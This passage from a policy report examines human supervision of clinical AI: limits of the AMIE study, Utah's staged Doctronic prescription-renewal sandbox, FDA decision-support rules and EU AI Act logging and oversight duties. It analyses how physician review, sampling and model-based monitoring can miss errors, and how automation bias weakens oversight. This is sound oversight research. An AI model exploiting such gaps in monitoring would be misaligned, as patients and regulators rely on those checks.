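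The surveys can't show whether the changes were improvements. Clinicians recorded their working differential after the visit, after speaking to the patient and, in most of the surveyed cases, reading AMIE's list. As with the AI-first group in Everett and colleagues' trial, a reviewer can't tell what the clinician would have thought without seeing the AI's output.

### No comparison group

Every patient in the study used AMIE before the visit. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the study therefore can't measure how much AMIE helps compared with the clinic's usual workflow. For example, it can't show whether the interviews shortened visits or prevented a missed diagnosis.

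Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation, but they filled in that survey only after a physician had spoken to them and corrected any mistakes. Some of the improvement may have come from talking to the physician, so this result also needs a comparison group.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Randomisation could show whether AI improves care in that setting. To learn how safe the AI is without a supervisor, the researchers would also have to vary the supervision, or at least record every correction and estimate what would have happened without the correction.

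### One physician per conversation

Live supervision used two clinicians for each patient, one to watch the interview and another to conduct the visit. Watching AMIE live occupied a physician for the whole conversation, unlike reviewing a finished g-AMIE interview. Many patients also needed help setting up the video call and screen sharing, and older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had a complicated history.

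Having a physician watch every conversation may be reasonable in a safety study. If each session took half an hour including the debrief, supervising 3,000 conversations would take one physician 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. An ordinary clinic would have to keep providing that supervision for every patient, which would defeat much of the purpose of using AI to relieve a shortage of doctors.

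The supervision also limited who could take part, because screen sharing ruled out mobile phones. Software that sent the chat directly to the supervisor could remove that barrier. It might also let one physician watch several conversations at once, but a physician reading one chat could then miss a warning sign in another.

Physicians may find it hard to pay close attention even when they supervise one conversation at a time. The seven supervisors averaged about 14 conversations each and never had to stop one. A physician who supervised every day might go months without a reason to intervene, and the study was too short to show whether they would still be paying attention when they needed to step in.

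## Utah's prescription renewals: physician review withdrawn in stages

In Boston, a physician watched every conversation AMIE had. Utah plans to reduce physician supervision in stages for a narrower task, renewing existing prescriptions. Physicians at first approve every renewal, later check each one after it has gone to the pharmacy, and finally check only a sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

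The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Utah announced the programme on 6 January 2026, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that it had started in December 2025.

### How the state made it legal

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state temporarily suspends particular rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree to the suspension.

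In this case that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence, and not to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on them. A renewal can therefore carry the name of someone who had no contact with the patient, so a later reviewer can't tell from the name on the bottle who made the decision.

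The sandbox covers only state rules. Federal device law still applies, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Published counts of the eligible drugs range from 190 to 192. The list includes blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

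A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and matches the name to the patient. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

The AI then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, and whether the patient has had the blood tests that the drug calls for. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It should escalate if it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or signs of a complication. Patients can ask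 for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a physician.

Nobody approves the interview questions, just as nobody approved g-AMIE's. The three phases in the agreement change only how physicians review the outcome.

| Phase | Who it covers | When a physician checks | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
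| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | After each renewal has gone out | A3 |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Monthly, for 5–10% of renewals | A3 |

The move to phase 2 crosses the delegation boundary. Physicians still read every case, but a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a physician objects.

### What the first 250 means

The signed agreement provides for physician review of 250 patients in total, but a spokesperson for the Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions of each medication class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 prescriptions. The office can amend the plan in writing and may have done so.

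The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have little more than one patient, and phase 1 might include only a few people on blood thinners. Under the spokesperson's rule, physicians would check 250 prescriptions for blood thinners and related drugs before the AI could issue one alone.

The agreement requires physicians to check every case in phase 2, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases.

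Ending phase 1 is supposed to require more than reaching 250 patients. The agreement lists three measures: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only physician agreement reveals much about safety, and the agreement sets no pass mark for any of the three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2, which leaves the decision to the office's judgement. The office can also end the agreement at any time.

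### What Doctronic logs and reports

Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and keep the log available for review. Each month it must tell the state how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints, any harm it learns of, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases.

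A reviewer could use such a log to check whether the AI asked about other medicines and what the patient answered. In its proposal, Doctronic also promises "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process", which is harder to deliver if the log contains only the model's stated reasons.

The agreement also exempts the AI from a state telehealth rule on generating medical records and making them available to patients. Privacy laws still apply, but patients lose one way to get the record of a renewal that went wrong.

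In phase 3, physicians review at most a tenth of renewals, and software does much of the checking. Doctronic plans to have a language model review every conversation, but that model may miss the same things as the system it is checking.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division of Professional Licensing, learned of the programme after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. In the letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

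The state refused the next day. It pointed out that in phase 1 a physician approves every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. This is a reasonable defence of phase 1, but it doesn't address the later phases, which test whether the AI can renew prescriptions without that approval.

The two sides also disagree about how much say doctors had. The state replied that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that the office adopted many of their suggestions. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The state also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board dealt with that objection on 21 May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's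 *Meeting Minutes* (2026). They also voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office.

The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. It points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to the staged design, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

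### Five months of results

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Press accounts report that physicians agreed with both 91% and 97% of these recommended renewals. Both figures are correct.

The first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The second physician usually thought the renewal could go ahead without it. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

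The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests. The real number of requests was probably much smaller.

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 22 |
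| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better measure of agreement because second physicians saw only the cases the first had not approved, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also checked the approved cases and asked for more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

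Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases. Since the programme was still in phase 1 in August, it had probably covered fewer than 250 patients by May, unless the state was using the larger count by medication class. With 250 requests, the 91% would be based on about 180 recommended renewals and have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. In a March analysis for *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University had criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation (summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The state has since begun an independent review of the reported data.

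Mello also found little evidence from before the launch. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent care video visits, in which the company's AI and the clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It tested a different task from prescription renewal, since a patient with a new sore throat raises different questions from one who has taken the same heart drug for six years.

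The Utah Office of AI Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

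### Agreement can hide a shared mistake

The agreement rates show that the AI isn't approving everything. If the physicians would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called overly cautious, a program that always recommended renewal would have matched the first physician in about 74% of cases. Doctronic's AI matched that physician in about 85%, counting both renewals and escalations.

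The AI's mistakes also tended to be overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

However, a case counts as a success under this measure even when the AI and the physician make the same mistake. For example, a man might want to renew metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear from the body. His kidney function has dropped since his last renewal. A blood test in his clinic's records shows this, but nobody has told him the result. He tells the AI that he has had his tests and feels fine. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the interview and agrees, and the case counts toward the 91% agreement rate.

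The physicians in Utah judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. They could have agreed in every case and still missed this man's problem. Some who asked for laboratory results may have had a similar concern, but a second physician usually overruled them. At the May meeting, board chair Alan Smith made the same point about patients who leave something out of their medical history, on purpose or by accident.

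The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is a fair standard for judgement calls, since no system can match every physician when physicians disagree. But agreement can't validate the interview itself, because two physicians who read the same incomplete interview may both miss what was left out.

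The physicians also saw the AI's recommendation before judging it, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The independent reviewers could avoid both problems by re-interviewing a random sample of patients, obtaining their laboratory results, and deciding on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Rare harm needs a much larger sample

By the rule of three, if none of the 250 patients in phase 1 came to serious harm, the upper limit on the true rate would be 1.2%. No serious harm among all 1,250 patients in phases 1 and 2 would lower that limit to 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

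These figures hold only if Doctronic hears about every harm. It has to report the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds two months after renewing a blood thinner will probably go to a hospital, and the hospital may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. A physician who reviews the case soon after the renewal goes out can't see harm that appears later either. Researchers could look for such harm by linking the renewals to hospital and pharmacy records, which would also show whether patients took their drugs more regularly.

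The monthly sample in phase 3 is too small to protect individual patients. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five are dangerous, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five, and a 5% sample has a 77% chance. Sampling is better at detecting a widespread fault. If 5% of renewals were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

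Another problem is that the system may change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. This might help patients whom the AI now sends to a physician needlessly, but the phase 1 agreement rate would then have been measured on an earlier version. The phases count patients in total, not by version. After any important change, the state could require a new period in which physicians review renewals before they are issued.

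### Does the AI need the patient's record?

The man with failing kidneys would be safer if the AI could see his blood test. In May the Utah Office of AI Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to a patient's electronic health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. A full record may also show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy, or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug.

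The office points out that human prescribers often lack this information too. Emergency doctors may have only a dispensing history and what the patient tells them. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with limited review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval. The office concedes in the memorandum, though, that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor at least meets the patient, and that past records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

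The office set out three options:

- **A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a clinician.
- **B:** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and ask patients who declined to give a reason.
- **C:** The rules would stay as they were.

The memorandum recommends option B, mainly because option A would keep some patients out. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. But those patients could still use the service under option A by accepting the free appointment. Option A would exclude only patients who have no retrievable record and refuse the appointment, and the memorandum doesn't estimate how many there are.

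The office also argues that option A would add little safety because the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and a physician reviews every renewal in phase 1. Neither argument is strong. Metformin is on the list, and the memorandum mentions a kidney test relevant to it. Physician review before issue is temporary, so it can't justify doing without the record in phases 2 and 3.

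In the memorandum, the office also proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current laboratory results on file, and see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules would help with mistakes that an agreement rate doesn't capture, because a missing test result would hold up the renewal even if neither the AI nor a physician noticed it was missing.

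The state's slides for the board later listed changes, including stronger requirements on health records, the removal of one drug, and new terms of service to clarify liability.

### The case for easier refills

The argument for accepting some risk is that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders say that "the status quo is the biggest risk." The office cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending. Doctronic adds in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. An AI can handle a request in minutes, at night and in several languages.

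They are right that the AI should be compared with the care patients actually get. A patient who waits six weeks for an appointment and stops taking a blood pressure drug may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect automated renewal. But the 125,000 deaths include people who forget their pills, dislike the side effects or can't pay. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including cost.

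Faster renewals may also mean that patients see their physicians less often. Mello notes that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other health problems. The agreement partly protects these visits by limiting how often a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

So far the state has only anecdotal evidence of benefit. It planned to measure most outcomes in later phases, once it had more evidence on safety. This order is cautious, but it means the office may have to decide whether to stop requiring physicians to approve renewals before it knows how much patients benefit. It could start measuring benefit in phase 1 by comparing how soon similar patients get their next refill with and without Doctronic.

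### Still in phase 1 as other pilots start

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In August, according to Fierce Healthcare, physicians were still approving every renewal, and the AI office had set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The original 12 months ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

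Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs, including weight-loss and diabetes medicines, once the system has proved safe. The state has also approved pilots from other companies, and in its slides it asks the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

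In one of the new pilots, the company Nolla Health has offered first prescriptions, rather than renewals, for mild and moderate acne since September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI uses photographs of the face and structured questions to choose from a fixed set of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

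The risks are lower than with a blood thinner, and a fixed set of treatments rules out many errors. But the AI now has to diagnose the patient, which a clinician has already done in the case of a renewal. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's if the clinicians saw only the photographs and answers the AI had collected.

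## The law's tests: independent review in the United States, logging and human oversight in Europe

Utah's sandbox leaves federal device law in place. Whether that law covers software that advises professionals depends partly on whether they can check the advice. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to build in logging and ways for people to intervene, and requires hospitals to use them.

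### Four conditions for leaving device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Depending on the risk, the developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

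1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
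4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

The law defines each condition by what the developer intends the function to do. A product could therefore meet the fourth condition even if busy doctors often accept its advice without checking it, as long as its design and labelling make checking possible.

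A software function that fails any of the four conditions isn't banned, but it remains a device and is subject to the FDA's device rules. A function that meets all four can be sold without FDA review, although the health secretary can bring it back under the rules after finding that it would probably have serious adverse health consequences.

The reviewer can be a nurse, pharmacist or technologist as well as a physician, because FDA's guidance on the four conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts them all as health care professionals. The conditions apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. Liu and Liu similarly assign autonomy levels to tasks rather than products.

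### What the professional has to be able to review

The guidance isn't binding, so a developer may meet the fourth condition in another way. The FDA recommends telling the user what the software is for, which patient data it needs, how the developer built it, and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the output should also include the relevant facts and identify missing or unexpected data.

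Two of the FDA's examples show how demanding the independent review condition can be. In one, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The doctor knows which patient data the software uses but can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient, so the FDA considers the software a device. A similar tool for chemotherapy meets the condition because it provides the reports and identifies the closest matches.

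In the other example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails the test partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. A language model could easily write a paragraph naming such variables, but they might not be the ones that most influenced its recommendation. The guidance mentions AI only in passing and doesn't recommend testing whether such explanations are accurate.

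The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation before acting. It cites automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because nothing prompted the user). A doctor makes an error of omission by signing the agent's orders for the woman with abdominal pain without noticing that the pregnancy test is missing.

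### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Critics of the 2022 version it replaced, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added restrictions the statute didn't contain (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made the 2026 changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

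The FDA still holds that software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment, rather than a list of options, fails the third condition. But it no longer plans to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show one diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. Such a tool is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law.

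This makes sense when only one answer is reasonable, since listing unlikely diagnoses would waste the doctor's time. But the software determines whether the alternatives are improbable before the doctor sees anything. If it showed only "appendicitis" for the woman with abdominal pain, her doctor couldn't tell whether it had evaluated the possibility of a pregnancy outside the womb. A list would at least show the doctor if that diagnosis was missing or ranked low.

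The other main change concerns urgent decisions. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the agency no longer considers time-critical use under the third condition but still does under the fourth. The relaxed enforcement therefore doesn't extend to urgent decisions. It can apply to a tool that gives a patient's risk of future heart problems, but not if the tool predicts problems in the next 24 hours.

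### Three configurations under the test

Suppose a company sells doctors a diagnostic chatbot. A doctor types in the woman's symptoms, examination findings and white cell count, and the chatbot lists five possible diagnoses. The chatbot probably meets the first three conditions, because the doctor entered ordinary medical information and received a list of options. It would fail the first if the doctor uploaded the woman's CT scan and asked for an interpretation.

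The fourth condition is less certain because she is in an emergency department. The FDA's examples of time-critical software include alerts for stroke and sepsis but not suspected appendicitis. A doctor usually has time to consider five diagnoses for abdominal pain, but a ruptured pregnancy outside the womb can kill within hours. The company could state that the chatbot is only for non-urgent care, though this wouldn't stop an emergency doctor from using it. In an ordinary clinic, the chatbot fits the exemption fairly well if it links its suggestions to sources, because the doctor can check the advice against those sources and the patient.

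The second configuration is an agent that works through her record and drafts orders for a doctor to sign. The FDA's examples of exempt functions come close to this. They include sets of orders for a professional to choose from and a prioritised list of diagnostic tests based on the patient's symptoms. But the statute describes software that displays information and makes recommendations, and it doesn't mention preparing an order that needs only a signature. A developer could argue that the draft is just a recommendation until the doctor signs, but one complete set of orders looks more like a specific output than like a list of options.

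An agent that can open anything in the health record could also easily use data that the exemption doesn't allow. The first condition lets software read a radiologist's report but not analyse the scan itself. It also rules out analysing patterns, and the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern even when the software gets them from the record. To keep the exemption, the developer would have to restrict the agent's tools.

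In the third configuration, software acts for a patient with no clinician present. It can't qualify, because the third condition requires that recommendations go to a professional and the fourth requires that the professional be able to review them. One example in the guidance, an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, is a device. However, software can legally be a device without a regulator having tested it. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's renewals.

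### When the basis is a chain of choices

The guidance works best for software that needs a known set of facts. For example, a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure might need the diagnosis, certain laboratory results and the patient's age. If a result is missing, the software can flag it.

An agent's information depends on its earlier choices. If nobody has specified that a woman with this kind of pain needs a pregnancy test, the software has no empty field to flag. The FDA recommends that software use inputs that "do not omit material information", which ought to cover the test. But the doctor still has to think of the test to notice that the agent omitted it.

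It is also unclear how much of the workup counts as the "basis" for the final recommendation. On a narrow reading, the basis for the woman's CT scan is her symptoms, her raised white cell count and a guideline, all of which the doctor can check in a minute or two. On a broad reading, it includes every choice that determined which facts entered her file. Decision2Care answers an average of 233 questions per workup, so spending five seconds on each would take a doctor about 19 minutes, which is enough time to interview the patient.

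The FDA recommends avoiding information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. This is sensible for a single recommendation, but in a long workup it lets the software determine which steps the doctor is most likely to read.

The fourth condition concerns "recommendations", but an agent like MIRA that orders a blood test and uses the result doesn't recommend that test to anyone. If intermediate steps aren't recommendations, a professional may be able to review the basis for the final recommendation but not how the agent reached it. Carrying out such steps might take the software outside the exemption anyway, but the guidance doesn't address this directly, and its examples mostly involve one output from identified data.

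AMIA, a US medical informatics association, raises a related objection in its proposed policies on human oversight. It argues that having clinicians review the output works only if they can understand the system and use it appropriately, and that their training is in medicine, not computation. The FDA's plain-language descriptions help when software applies a guideline to a few facts. They would help much less with a workup in which even the developer can't fully explain why the model chose each step.

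### The FDA asks about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers software that the FDA regulates as a device, so it matters most for agents that fall outside the exemption. The paper contains questions for the public and doesn't change any policy.

According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA would assess risk on two scales. The first is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The second is what the software does, in four steps: it informs, directs the user towards an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) gives a health risk score as an example from the bottom of the second scale, and prescribing medicines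 or starting a set of clinical orders as examples from the top.

The second scale resembles Liu and Liu's levels, but its third step could cover both an agent whose orders wait for a doctor's signature and an agent that sends orders while a doctor watches. Liu and Liu's delegation boundary lies between these two arrangements, so the FDA should separate them if it turns the scale into policy.

The FDA is also considering a testing approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A system would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as on real patients' records, with actors playing patients, or in a hospital where the system runs without affecting care. After approval, the system might have to repeat the tests, and clinicians might review a sample of its work.

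In return for this monitoring, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Lenz doubts it, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so even where its own guidance allows it. Reviewing only a sample, as in the last phase of Utah's programme, would also miss most rare errors.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has called for generative AI oversight that is based on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Earlier in the year, delegates at the AMA's annual meeting pressed for transparency and evidence-based care in all medical AI (*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, AMA, 2026).

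According to both the AMA and the FDA's paper, riskier software needs closer oversight. A workup's risk is harder to judge. Each of an agent's blood tests may be nearly harmless, so a regulator who rated the agent one action at a time could classify it as low-risk. That rating wouldn't account for the danger to the woman with abdominal pain, which comes from the test that the agent didn't order.

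### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical AI usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU device law requires an independent body to assess. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. A chatbot designed to help doctors diagnose could therefore be exempt from device rules in the United States and high-risk in Europe. Annex III of the Act separately lists some high-risk uses, including systems that triage emergency patients.

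Four articles matter most for oversight and auditing. The table applies them to the agent that orders tests for the woman with abdominal pain.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The developer | The system can automatically record events throughout its life | The log shows when the agent opened her record and ordered the scan |
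| 13, transparency | The developer | Instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and output | The hospital learns which patients the developer tested it on |
| 14, human oversight | The developer, partly through measures for the hospital to carry out | People can understand, override and stop the system | A doctor can cancel the scan |
| 26, use and log retention | The hospital | Competent people with enough authority oversee the system, and the hospital keeps its logs for at least six months | A trained doctor is responsible for overseeing it |

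Article 12 is fairly general about what a medical log must contain. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act lists entries in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A log of the agent's orders might therefore be enough, even if it left out the tests the agent considered and rejected. Decision2Care's log probably goes well beyond the minimum.

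Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The design must let overseers override the system and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but a doctor doesn't have to approve every action, so an agent at A3 could comply. A doctor would have little time to use a stop button on an agent that worked as fast as Decision2Care did on stored records. In a real hospital, the wait for test results would give a doctor time to step in, but the agent could still send each order before anyone had read it. A rule that held every CT order for approval would be more useful than a stop button.

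The article also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it names explicitly. Awareness may help, though physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial accepted flawed advice despite training.

A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, so six months is a short time to keep logs. Article 26 requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws may also set a longer one. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but it does not require them to keep a working copy of each version, which a reviewer would need to re-run a case.

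### How the Act joins device law, and when

European device law already requires clinical evidence that a product is safe and performs as claimed, and requires the manufacturer to monitor it after sale. The AI Act keeps these requirements and adds duties on logging, transparency and human oversight. A developer can combine the paperwork for the two laws, and the independent body that assesses the device also checks it against the AI Act.

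None of the four articles applies to medical AI yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

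One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Standards matter because the Act's articles are so general. A standard could specify what a clinical agent has to log, for example, and a developer that followed it could presume that it had complied.

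Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly postponed deadlines. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay is also bad for patients, because hospitals could use clinical agents for another 20 months before the logging and oversight duties begin.

The duties could still change before then. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify device law and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The EU would then have to write any equivalent requirements into device law.

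### A chance to check and a record of what happened

In the United States, developers can avoid device regulation by letting a professional review the reasons for their software's advice. They therefore have a good reason to show their sources and keep a clinician involved, but the exemption doesn't require them to keep a log. If an exempt chatbot gave bad advice, the doctor might be able to spot the error at the time, but an investigator might later find no record of the advice.

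In Europe, a medical system classified as high-risk must keep logs and let people intervene, even if a doctor can easily follow its reasoning. The logs would show an investigator that the agent ordered the woman's scan and when. But the doctor overseeing the agent might still not know why it chose the scan, because Article 13 only requires the system to be transparent enough for people to interpret and use its output. It doesn't require a faithful account of each choice inside the model.

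Neither law requires developers to prove that reviewers catch errors. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth condition. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the software's reasons without showing that they notice when those reasons are wrong. The AI Act requires competent overseers and a design that makes effective oversight possible, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must detect.

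A developer could measure this by adapting Qazi and colleagues' planted-error experiment to remove necessary tests from drafted workups instead of altering advice. American developers could include the experiment in their usability testing, and European developers could use its results as evidence that their systems meet Article 14.

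## Who answers for an error: the American Medical Association's proposals and their critics

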